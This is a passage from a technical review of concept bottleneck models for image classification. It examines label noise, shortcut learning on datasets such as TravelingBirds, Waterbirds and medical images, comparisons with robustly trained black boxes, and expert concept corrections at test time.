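A bottleneck model depends on its concept labels, so errors in them can outweigh the benefit of having them. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped a share of the yes-or-no concept labels before training on CUB and AwA2, a newer version of the animal dataset with 50 classes.

| Concept labels flipped | Bird species accuracy, % | Animal class accuracy, % |
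|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | 86.5 |
| 20% | 50.4 | 82.3 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 41.9 |

The bird model loses almost a third of its accuracy when 20% of the concept labels are wrong, while the animal model loses little. This is probably because similar bird species may differ in only a few concepts, so a few mistakes are enough to make the model confuse them. A black box doesn't use concept labels, so these errors can't affect it.

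Average concept accuracy hides most of the damage from label noise. On CUB, it fell only from 96.5% to 85.4% when 40% of the labels were flipped. For each species, Park and colleagues identified the concepts that lost more accuracy than average, about 23% of the list. The model got these right only 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the others. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the prediction were all in this group.

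Errors in the final labels did far less harm. Flipping both kinds of label was hardly worse than flipping the concept labels alone. Park and colleagues suggest that the label predictor, a single linear layer, is too simple to memorise wrong species labels. This agrees with the linear example, where concept supervision helps most when people can label concepts more reliably than the final answer.

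Random flips are in one respect a milder test than real annotation errors. If the flips are independent across photographs, a majority vote over the 30 or so training photographs of a species would correct nearly all the errors at a 20% flip rate. Real annotators often repeat the same mistake, such as calling a reddish-brown belly red, and a vote doesn't correct mistakes that most annotators share.

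Park and colleagues slightly reduced the damage from wrong labels with sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights where small changes barely affect the loss. It raised bird classification accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2% with 20% of the labels flipped, but only from 4.0% to 5.0% with 40% flipped. It also raised accuracy with clean labels by 4.7 points, so it seems to help generally rather than specifically with bad labels. Concept embedding models were more robust and reached 54.5% with 40% of the labels flipped, possibly because their vectors can carry information that doesn't come from the wrong labels.

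The learning curves of Koh and colleagues don't show what happens when only concept labels are missing, because removing an X-ray removed both its grade and its concepts. Suppose that, in the linear example, only 200 training examples have concept labels, while any number have final labels. An independently trained bottleneck can use only those 200, so its excess error stays at 0.18 however many other examples are added. The direct model can use all the examples and reaches the same error at about 720. Joint training could also learn from the examples without concept labels, but only the label loss would train the concept predictor on them, so its outputs could drift from the named concepts.

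### Where the curves cross

When training images have concept labels, the training set size at which the lead switches between the bottleneck and the black box is poorly measured. Koh and colleagues found no such crossover on knee X-rays at the sizes they tested, and the bottleneck was still ahead with all 21,340 training images. On CUB, the lead switched between the joint model and the black box somewhere below 30 photographs per species, but they don't report the exact number.

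For most datasets, LaBo's results are detailed enough to show a range of training set sizes within which the linear probe overtakes LaBo. The table gives the two ends of that range as numbers of images, with LaBo ahead at the smaller number and the linear probe ahead at the larger.

| Dataset | Images per class | Training images in total |
|---|---|---|
| RESISC45 (satellite images) | 1 to 2 | 45 to 90 |
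| FGVC-Aircraft | 2 to 4 | 204 to 408 |
| CUB | 2 to 4 | 400 to 800 |
| ImageNet | 2 to 4 | 2,000 to 4,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 to 8 | 40 to 80 |
| DTD (textures) | 4 to 8 | 188 to 376 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 to 8 | 400 to 800 |
| Food-101 | 4 to 8 | 404 to 808 |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 8 to 16 | 808 to 1,616 |

Some of these brackets rest on differences of less than half a percentage point, so the true crossover could lie just outside them. The table omits Flowers-102, where LaBo was never ahead, and HAM10000, a set of skin lesion images, where the lead changed several times. With all 1.28 million ImageNet training images, the two models were nearly equal, at 84.0% for LaBo and 83.9% for the probe.

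The total number of images at the crossover ranges from fewer than 100 to several thousand, but the number per class is always between 1 and 16. This pattern would be expected if LaBo's lead comes from information about each class in its pretrained models, since a few images of a class can supply much the same information. These crossovers are therefore weak evidence about how long an advantage from hand-labelled concepts, like the one on knees, would last.

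## Evidence from changed backgrounds and broken correlations

The bottleneck's lead on small training sets usually disappeared with more training images, but more images don't stop a model from relying on a shortcut, such as recognising a bird by its surroundings. Several research groups have tested whether a bottleneck helps with such shortcuts by training models on images in which an irrelevant cue is linked to the label, then testing them on images in which that link is broken.

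### Birds in the wrong places

Koh and colleagues built a dataset called TravelingBirds from the CUB photographs:

1. They cut each bird out of its photograph, using the outlines that come with CUB, and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs sorted by type of location.
2. For training, they gave each of the 200 species its own randomly chosen type of place. Every black-billed cuckoo, for example, appeared on a forest path.
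3. For testing, they shuffled the pairings, so the cuckoos moved to coffee shops.

The cuckoo's features still indicate its species, but the background now indicates a different one. The table compares errors on TravelingBirds with errors on the ordinary CUB photographs.

| Model | Species error, ordinary photographs, % | Species error, changed backgrounds, % | Concept error, ordinary photographs, % | Concept error, changed backgrounds, % |
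|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0 | 48.2 ± 0.8 | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3 | 49.6 ± 0.9 | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9 | 48.2 ± 1.8 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Black box | 17.5 | 62.7 ± 1.3 | – | – |

The black box goes from 2.4 percentage points ahead of the joint bottleneck to 14.5 points behind it, a difference far larger than the variation between runs. But the bottleneck models still misidentify the species in almost half of the images. They avoid less than a quarter of the black box's errors, and their error rates are at least twice as high as on ordinary photographs. Some of that increase may come from the pasting, which could make birds harder to recognise on any background.

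A concept error of 7% is also less impressive than it sounds, because a concept is absent about nine times as often as it is present. A predictor that always answered "absent" would be wrong only about 10% of the time.

Later designs have improved on these results. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a model that learns which concepts and labels tend to occur together and can use this to correct a doubtful concept prediction. The model reached 58.4% accuracy on TravelingBirds, compared with 51.8% for the best of the original bottlenecks and 37.3% for the black box. The paper took the older figures from Koh and colleagues rather than retraining the models, so differences in training could account for part of the gain.

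More flexible concept layers can lose some of the protection. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) introduces a model that represents each concept with a vector. On the changed backgrounds, this model was less accurate than ordinary bottlenecks before any expert correction. The paper suggests that a concept with a fixed meaning can carry less background information than a vector that varies with the image. However, hybrid models also did better than the vector model, despite their unlabelled units. The ordinary bottlenecks lost their advantage when the concept list was incomplete.

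### Why shared concepts weaken the shortcut

Koh and colleagues attribute their result to the fact that many species share each concept. Suppose m of the 200 species have a black wing, and each species has the same number of photographs. In the training images, the correlation between "black wing" and the background of any one of those species is

```
√( (200 − m) / (199m) )
```

If 20 species have black wings, the correlation between black wings and the background of any one of those species is 0.21. For a concept found in only one species, the correlation is 1, the same as between that species' label and its background, so predicting the concept would offer no protection against a change of background. Koh and colleagues had already dropped concepts present in fewer than 10 species, which limits the correlation to at most 0.31.

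A network could still infer the species from the background and then predict that species' concepts. But to predict "black wing" this way, it would have to associate 20 different kinds of scene with the concept, whereas the wing looks much the same in all of them. The wing is therefore probably easier to learn, but a network may well use both, which would explain why the concept errors roughly doubled when the backgrounds changed.

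### Shortcuts inside the concept predictor

A concept predictor can also rely on the wrong part of the bird. Margeloiu and colleagues checked this with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a given output. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" did not pick out the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that the bird's eye was often important for unrelated concepts.

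Saliency maps are uncertain evidence, and Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspect that existing methods are poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. Even if the maps are right, a predictor that infers the wing pattern from the rest of the bird could still work when the scene changes. It would fail if the usual combination of features changed, for example on a bird with a familiar body and an unfamiliar wing.

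In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) ran a more direct test by erasing the bill from a bird photograph. The model still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. It remained confident about two of these concepts even after they removed the whole head.

They then measured the effect of correlated concepts in computer-generated images. Each image contained two to four solid shapes, and the concepts were the six possible shapes, such as a cube or a torus (a ring). They controlled how often two of the shapes appeared together in each training set of 10,000 images, then tested the models on images in which all the shapes appeared independently of one another.

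With the full training set, the model reliably recognised the icosphere, a many-sided ball, until its correlation with the torus reached about 0.9. With fewer training images, accuracy began to fall at lower correlations. When the two shapes always appeared together, the model identified the torus correctly in 99.5% of test images and the icosphere in 43.1%. It had learned the torus, which was easier, and used it as a substitute for the icosphere.

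A correlation between two concepts could also lower accuracy on a third. When the cube always appeared with the torus, accuracy fell to 44.0% for the cube and to 77.2% for the cylinder, which had not been correlated with either. Training a separate network for each concept restored accuracy to about 98% for the cylinder but did not help with the cube. To learn the cube, the model needs images that show the cube or the torus without the other.

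When a few such images exist, giving them more weight in training helps. At a correlation of 0.94, a weight of 14 raised icosphere accuracy from 71.9% to 80.6%.

Concepts in real datasets are correlated too. In CUB, Heidemann and colleagues found that 119 of 5,095 concept pairs, such as yellow belly and yellow underparts, had a correlation above 0.6. For strongly correlated pairs, the model was less accurate on images where only one of the two concepts was present. Testing on TravelingBirds can't reveal this weakness, because changing the backgrounds leaves the combinations of bird features intact.

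### Coloured backgrounds and coop-CBM

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, tested bottleneck models on photographs of birds against plain coloured backgrounds. They gave each species a random colour, which appeared behind 80% of its training photographs. The colour matched the species in 80% of one test set and 30% of the other. In a second task, classifying celebrity photographs as male or female, they linked blond hair to women in training and tested on more blond men.

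The paper's own design, coop-CBM, adds a second label output to the concept predictor. This output bypasses the concepts and is used only to train the layers it shares with them, so the final label still comes from the concepts alone. An optional loss trains the network to give similar internal features to images that share a concept and unrelated features to images that don't.

| Model | Birds, usual colours, % | Birds, changed colours, % | Faces, usual hair colours, % | Faces, changed hair colours, % |
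|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 86.9 | 27.7 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| Independent bottleneck | 81.1 | 30.9 | 93.8 | 76.2 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 81.2 | 30.8 | 93.8 | 76.1 |
| Joint bottleneck | 83.6 | 32.9 | 94.7 | 80.1 |
| Concept embedding model | 84.0 | 34.0 | 95.2 | 81.0 |
| coop-CBM | 84.9 | 35.4 | 95.4 | 81.3 |
| coop-CBM with the extra loss | 85.8 | 36.2 | 95.9 | 82.0 |

Every concept-based model beats the black box on birds with changed colours, by 3.1 to 8.5 points. The bird figures vary by two to three points, so the smallest lead could be due to chance. The independent and sequential models have no advantage on the changed faces.

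The bird figures are also hard to reconcile with the design. The black box scored 86.9% when 80% of the colours matched, so it must have got at least a third of the mismatched images right. It should then have scored at least 54% when 30% of the colours matched, but it scored 27.7%. The two test sets therefore probably differed in something besides the share of matching colours, such as which colours appeared on the mismatched images.

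It is also unclear how much coop-CBM itself contributes. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a rerun in which coop-CBM, with extra tuning, had about the same ordinary accuracy as a standard bottleneck. The rerun did not test changed backgrounds.

The benefit of a bottleneck largely disappears when the shift involves something that wasn't correlated with the label in training. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou applied seven kinds of corruption to the bird photographs, including blur, snow and fog. Average accuracy was 63.3% for the black box, 63.4% for the joint bottleneck and about 62% for the other two standard bottlenecks. Fog wasn't tied to any species in training, so no model could have learned to use it as a shortcut.

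### Deleting an unreliable concept

A readable concept layer also lets a person remove a cue they distrust. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) convert a trained network into a bottleneck model. For each concept, they find the direction in the network's features that best separates images with the concept from images without it. An image's position along these directions gives its concept scores, and a linear layer predicts the label from these scores. They also built a hybrid version with a direct path from the original features to the label.

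They tested this on ten shifts made from MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by the objects that appear together. In one shift, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, but no test photograph of a table did. To edit the model, they set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero, then scaled up the class's remaining positive weights to compensate. The table gives average accuracy on the shifted test images.

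| Edit | Post-hoc bottleneck, % | With a direct path, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 65.7 |
| Delete the concept | 68.6 | 67.2 |
| Delete it and rescale the other weights | 75.0 | 71.3 |
| Retrain on images like the test images | 85.9 | 86.1 |

Before editing, the bottleneck was no more robust than the hybrid, so a concept layer alone gave no protection. This is expected when "dog" is one of the concepts. Deleting that concept and rescaling recovered nearly half of the gain from retraining, without any new images. Editing helped the hybrid less because its direct path could still carry information about the dog.

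In this test, the researchers knew which concept to delete. In a second test, Yuksekgonul and colleagues showed 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers the ten most influential concepts for a class and asked which to remove. The volunteers didn't know what the shift was and spent an average of 34 seconds on each of nine models. Their choices raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 71.9%, while deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. Every volunteer improved average accuracy across the nine models, but only eight improved all nine. The gain came from the volunteers' knowledge of objects such as keyboards and tables, which the concept layer let them apply.

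Deleting background concepts can also hurt performance. Waterbirds is a simpler relative of TravelingBirds, with only two classes and two kinds of background. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) describes it as CUB birds pasted onto scenes from Places, with 95% of training waterbirds over water and 95% of landbirds over land. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, deleting the background concepts from a trained model without retraining it raised performance on landbirds over water by about 40 percentage points, but lowered performance on waterbirds by 23 points over land and 53 over water. The model had probably relied on water as its main evidence for a waterbird, and without it labelled most birds as landbirds.

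Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, therefore retrain the model after an expert has removed concepts. They point out that the remaining concepts may still carry traces of the removed ones, and that the model may never have learned to use the relevant concepts properly. Their method, CBDebug, reuses the unwanted concepts to correct the training data:

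1. The original model scores every training image for the removed concepts, such as "beach".
2. A second classifier learns to distinguish the real pairings of these scores with class labels from pairings in which the labels have been shuffled.
3. Each image gets a weight of η/(1 − η), where η is the classifier's estimated probability that its pairing came from the shuffled set.
4. The method alters some images that follow the unwanted pattern, for example by adding bamboo to a waterbird's watery background, and retrains the model on the weighted images.

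If waterbirds and landbirds were equally common and 95% were on their usual background, an image of a bird on the wrong background would have a weight of 10, about 19 times the weight of 0.53 for a bird on its usual background. CBDebug improved worst-group accuracy by up to 26% over the original bottleneck model.

### Medical images with planted shortcuts

*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) tested bottlenecks on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, using ten two-class tasks, each with a misleading cue. In one task, every training image of the first disease came from one X-ray collection and every training image of the second came from another, and the test images reversed the pairing. The other cues included sex, age, race and the patient's position during the X-ray.

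Their model, KnoBo, gets its concepts from medical literature. From passages retrieved from PubMed, a database of medical research, GPT-4 generates 150 yes-or-no questions such as "Is there lung collapse?". The concept predictors train on a separate collection of images with written reports. For X-rays, a language model answers the questions from each doctor's report. For skin images, GPT-4V generated the descriptions. A linear layer then predicts the diagnosis, with a penalty when a concept's effect goes in the opposite direction to the one a language model predicted.

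The table gives average accuracy on images with the training cue, on images with the cue reversed, and on ten ordinary datasets with no planted cue.

| Model | X-rays, same cue, % | X-rays, reversed, % | X-rays, ordinary, % | Skin, same cue, % | Skin, reversed, % | Skin, ordinary, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned black box (ViT-L/14) | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| Linear probe | 95.2 | 30.7 | 73.8 | 91.9 | 52.1 | 82.8 |
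| Concept data, no bottleneck | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck with a direct path | 95.2 | 30.6 | 74.7 | 92.2 | 52.0 | 81.7 |
| LaBo | 93.5 | 34.8 | 72.1 | 89.9 | 51.4 | 80.0 |
| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 |

On the reversed X-rays, KnoBo was 58.8% accurate, 41.8 points above the fine-tuned black box's 17%. Random guessing would score 50%, so KnoBo's result is still weak, and it was below 50% when the cue was age or position. The black box's 17% means it mostly followed the cue to the wrong answer.

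KnoBo's loss of accuracy on ordinary data depends on the type of image. It is only 0.7 points behind the linear probe on X-rays, but on skin lesions it is 6.2 points behind the fine-tuned black box and makes about 40% more errors. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues attribute the larger gap to the lack of a large collection of skin images for training the concept predictors.

The network in the third row of the table was fine-tuned on the same concept data as KnoBo, but its label layer can use all of its features. Comparing it with KnoBo helps to separate the effect of the concept data from that of the bottleneck, which the TravelingBirds results can't do. The next table gives the network's accuracy on the reversed images and lists separately the two tasks in which the cue was the source of the image.

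| Model | Average of the eight other tasks, % | X-ray collection as the cue, % | Skin clinic as the cue, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 47.5 | 6.8 | 27.1 |
| Concept data, no bottleneck | 63.9 | 31.8 | 27.9 |
| KnoBo | 65.5 | 52.3 | 77.5 |

On eight of the tasks, the concept data raise accuracy by about 16 points and KnoBo adds only 1.6 more, which supports the view that the extra labels matter more than the bottleneck. On the other two, KnoBo is 20 and 50 points ahead of the network given the same concept data. A hospital's equipment can leave subtle traces throughout an image. A label layer with access to all the features can pick up these traces, but a list of medical questions probably leaves most of them out.

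The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bottleneck, because KnoBo also has the penalty based on medical knowledge, and that penalty improved its accuracy on reversed images. The network without a bottleneck also performed poorly on ordinary X-rays, so its fine-tuning may have damaged some useful features. KnoBo's five individual skin results average 71.9%, slightly above the 70.5% in the published summary, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison.

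The post-hoc model in the table uses KnoBo's list of concepts and adds a direct path to the label. Its results on reversed images are almost identical to the linear probe's, which is strong evidence that a direct path can reintroduce a shortcut. KnoBo also learned its concepts from separate images without the planted cues, whereas the concept predictors in TravelingBirds learned from images in which the background always indicated the species.

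### Black boxes trained to resist shortcuts

All of these comparisons use black boxes trained in the ordinary way. Other training methods make a black box less dependent on a known shortcut, and researchers often test them on Waterbirds. Its two classes and two backgrounds make four groups, of which landbirds over water and waterbirds over land are rare in training.

*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that an ordinary network reached 90.7% average accuracy on Waterbirds but only 64.9% on its worst group. When the training set contained no birds on the wrong background, these figures fell to 74.8% and 46.4%.

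Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, changes what training tries to minimise:

```
ordinary training:   minimise   E[ L(h(X), Y) ]
group DRO:           minimise   max over groups g of  E[ L(h(X), Y) | g ]
```

Here h is the network and L is its loss. In practice, the method keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high, so waterbirds over land count for more until the network classifies them better. In the earlier example with webbed feet and backgrounds, group DRO would favor a network that relies on the feet, as the bottleneck does. Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, which on Waterbirds means a background label as well as a class label.

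Last-layer retraining takes a normally trained network, freezes everything except the final linear layer, and refits that layer on a separate set of images in which class and background are unrelated. This set can be small, and only its images need group labels.

The method works if the network has already learned useful features of the bird and merely gives too much weight to the background. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) provides evidence that networks do learn such features. Networks trained to identify the background, with the bird as the misleading cue, did so accurately in images without a bird but did badly when bird and background conflicted. They had therefore learned the right feature but relied on it too little. The paper found the same pattern in the standard bird task.

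These methods and the bottleneck designs need different kinds of help:

| Method | Extra information | Must someone identify the unreliable cue? | Are images that break the link needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | A group label for every training image | Yes | Yes |
| Last-layer retraining | Group labels for a separate balanced set | Yes | Yes, in the separate set |
| Ordinary bottleneck | Concept labels for each image or class | No, if the concepts exclude it | No |
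| Post-hoc bottleneck with deletion | Example images or descriptions of each concept | Yes | No |
| KnoBo | Medical texts, and separate images with reports | No | No |

When there is one known cue, group labels take much less work to collect than concept labels. Waterbirds needs only a single "land or water" label per image, while the CUB bottleneck uses 112 concepts. But in TravelingBirds each species appears on only one type of background, so group DRO has no exceptions to upweight. The same is true of KnoBo's medical tasks. Last-layer retraining could still work, but only with extra images that break the link.

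Group DRO also assumes that each group looks the same at test time as in training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes a version of Waterbirds in which the mix of species within the rarest group changes. Most of the robust methods tested had notably lower worst-group accuracy on this version. A bottleneck might cope better if the new species shared familiar concepts such as webbed feet, but the experiment did not include one.

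Koh and colleagues, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, and Yang, Gandhi and colleagues did not compare bottleneck models with black boxes trained with group DRO or last-layer retraining, so their results show an advantage only over ordinary black boxes. Enouen and Galhotra come closest to connecting the two approaches, because CBDebug applies a robust training method to a bottleneck. They chose reweighting over group DRO because the latter would require sorting continuous concept scores into distinct groups. They mainly compare CBDebug with other ways of retraining bottlenecks. A direct test on Waterbirds would compare a bottleneck with a robustly trained black box, giving both the same pretrained backbone and the same information about which cue is unreliable.

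The choice of backbone also affects robustness. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) found that pretrained vision transformers, a newer type of image network, were more robust on Waterbirds than the convolutional networks it tested. The black box in TravelingBirds was convolutional, so a transformer might narrow the bottleneck's lead. But the fine-tuned black box that scored 17% on the reversed X-rays was a transformer, so using one doesn't guarantee robustness.

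Black boxes can also improve without group labels for training images. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) corrects for the background in CLIP's image features when CLIP classifies images without task-specific training. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 32.3 points across several versions of CLIP. A bottleneck built on CLIP would need to beat this corrected version, as well as CLIP itself, to show that its concepts add something a black box can't get with less effort.

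## Evidence from expert correction at test time

A concept intervention corrects the model on a single case, whereas volunteers who deleted a concept such as "dog" from a model changed its behaviour on every image. An improvement is unsurprising because the person adds information. Whether it is evidence for the bottleneck depends on how much of the answer the person supplies and what else they could have done with the time.

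### What one correction does

Suppose a label predictor answers a yes-or-no question from three concepts:

```
score  = −2 + 3c₁ + 2c₂ − c₃
P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))
```

If the concept predictor outputs 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.3 and the predicted probability of "yes" is 0.57. When an expert corrects a concept, the score changes by that concept's weight times the difference between the true value and the predicted one.

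| Correction | Change in score | P(yes) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.57 | Yes |
| c₁ to 0 | −0.6 | 0.43 | No |
| c₃ to 0 | +0.1 | 0.60 | Yes |

Correcting c₁ flips the answer, while correcting c₃ only makes the model slightly more confident. The concept predictor was already roughly right about c₁, since 0.2 means "probably absent", but c₁ has a weight of 3, so removing the remaining uncertainty was enough to change the answer.

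### Corrected knees and birds

For knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues set the order of corrections in advance. They measured on validation data how much supplying the true value of each concept improved the predicted grade, and corrected the most useful concepts first. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the bottleneck model's error from above 0.4, slightly better than the black box's 0.441, to about 0.3.

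On the CUB bird dataset, the bottleneck models are less accurate than the black box before any correction. Each correction covers a group of related concepts, because a person who looks at a wing will name its colour instead of answering yes or no for each possible colour. CUB has 28 such groups. Koh and colleagues corrected them in random order, and accuracy improved substantially only after they had corrected several. They plot the results but don't report how many groups must be corrected before a model's error falls below the black box's 17.5%.

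Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* that correcting 11 groups in random order halved the error on CUB. As a rough guide, the same reduction would take a model that starts at 24% error, like the independent one of Koh and colleagues, to 12%, so its error would fall below the black box's somewhere before the eleventh group.

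Independently trained models responded best to correction on both tasks. Their label predictors learned from true concept values, the kind an expert's correction supplies, while those of the sequential and joint models learned from predicted values. On the knee task, the independent model was slightly worse than the other two without corrections but better than both when all ten concepts were corrected. A ranking of models by their accuracy without corrections can therefore reverse when an expert corrects the concepts.

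The bird models showed a similar trade-off. The usual joint model passes raw scores to the label predictor, so a correction has to use a stand-in value for "yes" or "no". Koh and colleagues also trained a joint model that passes probabilities, which a person can set to 0 or 1. Corrections helped this version more, but its error before any correction was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the usual version. For reasons that remain unexplained, corrections helped less when they replaced the three-layer label predictor for knees with a single linear layer, even though accuracy before correction was similar.

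### When a true correction makes the answer worse

Leakage can make an accurate correction harmful. In the three-concept example, suppose the right answer is "yes" and c₁ is absent. The concept predictor outputs 0.2 for c₁ instead of 0 because of an unlisted feature that looks a little like c₁ and is common in the "yes" class. A label predictor trained on such outputs learns to use the extra 0.2. Correcting c₁ to 0 removes that information and changes the model's answer from right to wrong.

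Correcting concepts can increase a model's error. Koh and colleagues found a slight increase when they replaced predicted concept values with true ones in a joint knee model that put very little weight on the concepts (λ = 0.01). Shin and colleagues found that corrections increased the error of their sequential and joint models on SkinCon, a set of skin disease images with concept labels from domain experts, whatever order they used. They suspect the cause is leakage combined with a limited list of concepts, but they did not test this.

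Rounding every predicted concept to 0 or 1 before it reaches the label predictor prevents this. It also discards useful information, so the model has a higher error before any corrections. Shin and colleagues found that correcting the most uncertain concepts first quickly closed the gap with the unrounded model.

Corrections can also do harm when they record hidden features as absent, a problem separate from leakage. This is common practice when part of a bird is out of view, and Koh and colleagues describe doing it in their appendix. Shin and colleagues tested the practice on images for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. The error rose to more than seven times its starting level. If a black tern's wing is hidden, for example, entering "no" for "black wing" counts against the right answer because the species has black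 wings.

### Choosing which concept to ask about

Most random questions are wasted on concepts that the model already predicts well. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed a policy called CooP that ranks the concepts separately for each image:

```
priority of concept i = α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost
```

Uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted concept, which is highest at a probability of 0.5. Influence is the difference between the current answer's probability and its expected probability after the correction. Cost is the price of asking the expert. The weights on these three terms are tuned on held-out data.

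In the three-concept example, c₁ has the highest uncertainty because 0.2 is closest to 0.5. It also has the most influence, at 0.047, compared with 0.004 for c₂ and less than 0.001 for c₃. CooP would therefore select c₁ for correction first, and correcting it flips the answer. However, the influence score can understate a concept's effect because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Correcting c₃ would move the probability to either 0.60 or 0.35, but the expected value is still 0.57. One of the policies that Shin and colleagues tested avoids this by averaging the sizes of the possible changes.

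Chauhan and colleagues tested CooP on CUB, on the knee X-rays and on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. CooP beat asking questions at random or in a fixed order. The size of the benefit is unclear, because they report the gain from five questions as 5–10% over competitive baselines in one place and 20–25% over fixed orders in another. An oracle that knew the right label and chose the most helpful concept at each step did noticeably better than CooP, so there is room for better policies.

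They also accounted for some concepts being harder to label than others. For chest X-rays, they consulted domain experts and assigned an effort score of 1 to findings that are very easy to label, 3 to moderately difficult ones and 10 to very difficult ones. A policy that took these scores into account reached higher accuracy for the same total effort than one that ignored them.

Shin and colleagues found that asking about the most uncertain concept first meant many fewer questions were needed on CUB. The table gives the number of corrections per image needed to halve the species error.

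| Order of questions | Single concepts, out of 112 | Groups of concepts, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43 | 11 |
| Most uncertain first | 12 | 7 |

The reduction in corrections is smaller when concepts are corrected in groups, which is more realistic for a person describing a bird. On SkinCon, informed policies had a smaller advantage over choosing questions at random, and a different policy did best. Shin and colleagues also found that dividing a fixed number of corrections across a batch of images, with more going to difficult images, worked better than giving every image the same number.

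### Training a model to use corrections

A model trained in the usual way never encounters a correction before it goes into use. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, simulate corrections while training a concept embedding model. Each training step works as follows:

1. Every concept has a 25% chance of receiving its true value at the start.
2. A learned policy selects up to six more concepts to correct, one at a time. It learns by imitating an oracle that knows the right label.
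3. The loss counts label errors both before and after the extra corrections. An error after T corrections counts 1.1ᵀ times as much, or about 1.8 times as much after six.

Before any correction, the model reached about 78% accuracy on CUB, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary concept embedding model. Correcting about a quarter of the concepts, chosen at random, raised accuracy on CUB and CelebA by about 10%, and the model then outperformed every other bottleneck design in the comparison. After many corrections, it did better with randomly chosen concepts than the ordinary embedding model did with concepts chosen by an oracle.

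Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also detected more leakage in this model than in ordinary bottlenecks and embedding models. In an embedding model, a correction selects one of two vectors, "present" or "absent". The network computes both from the image, so leaked information remains after the correction, whereas in an ordinary bottleneck the corrected number overwrites it. The researchers suggest that leakage may be healthy in models built to accommodate it. The same training also made the model respond more strongly to deliberately wrong corrections.

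### Spreading a correction to related concepts

A correction normally changes only the concept that the person addressed. If a birdwatcher says that a bird is mainly yellow, the model keeps its old value for "yellow crown", although the crown is now more likely to be yellow too. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, treat the concept scores as draws from a normal distribution with correlations between concepts. The network predicts its mean μ and covariance Σ for each image. When a person corrects the concepts in a set S, the mean scores of the rest become

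```
new μ_rest = μ_rest + Σ_rest,S × (Σ_S,S)⁻¹ × (η_S − μ_S)
```

where η_S holds the new scores of the corrected concepts. Suppose "mainly yellow" and "yellow crown" both have a mean score of −0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.38, with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The method moves a corrected score as far as a 99% confidence region allows, which is 2.58 here. The score for "yellow crown" then rises by 0.8 × 2.58, or 2.06, and its probability goes from 0.38 to about 0.83 without a second question.

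Modelling the correlations did not reduce accuracy before correction. On CUB, the stochastic model initially classified 69.9% of images correctly, compared with 67.7% for a standard bottleneck that passes yes-or-no values and 69.6% for a concept embedding model. Its accuracy then rose faster than the other models', especially over the first few corrections. An earlier design, which predicts the concepts one after another, matched its accuracy when nearly all the concepts had been corrected, but took 15 times as long to run on the test set.

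The benefit depends on whether the learned correlations hold for the image. If a bird has an unusual combination of features, an accurate correction to one concept can shift a correct prediction for another toward the wrong value. A mistaken correction also affects predictions for correlated concepts, and Vandenhirtz and colleagues leave the user's uncertainty to future work. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends the idea to unnamed variables that hold information missing from the concept list. Correcting a named concept can then update these variables too, and the training objective rewards the model for staying responsive to corrections.

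These designs show how a bottleneck model can make better use of a correction. Their main comparisons are with other bottleneck models, so they don't show how many corrections a bottleneck model needs to outperform a black box.

### What the stored labels give away

The "expert" in all of these experiments is a program that looks up the dataset's concept label. CUB gives every bird of a species the same concept labels, so the full set of corrections identifies the species. Shin and colleagues saw the error fall to 0% once they had corrected every concept. In principle, eight yes-or-no answers are enough to tell 200 species apart. Correcting concepts on CUB is therefore much like asking yes-or-no questions of someone who already knows the species.

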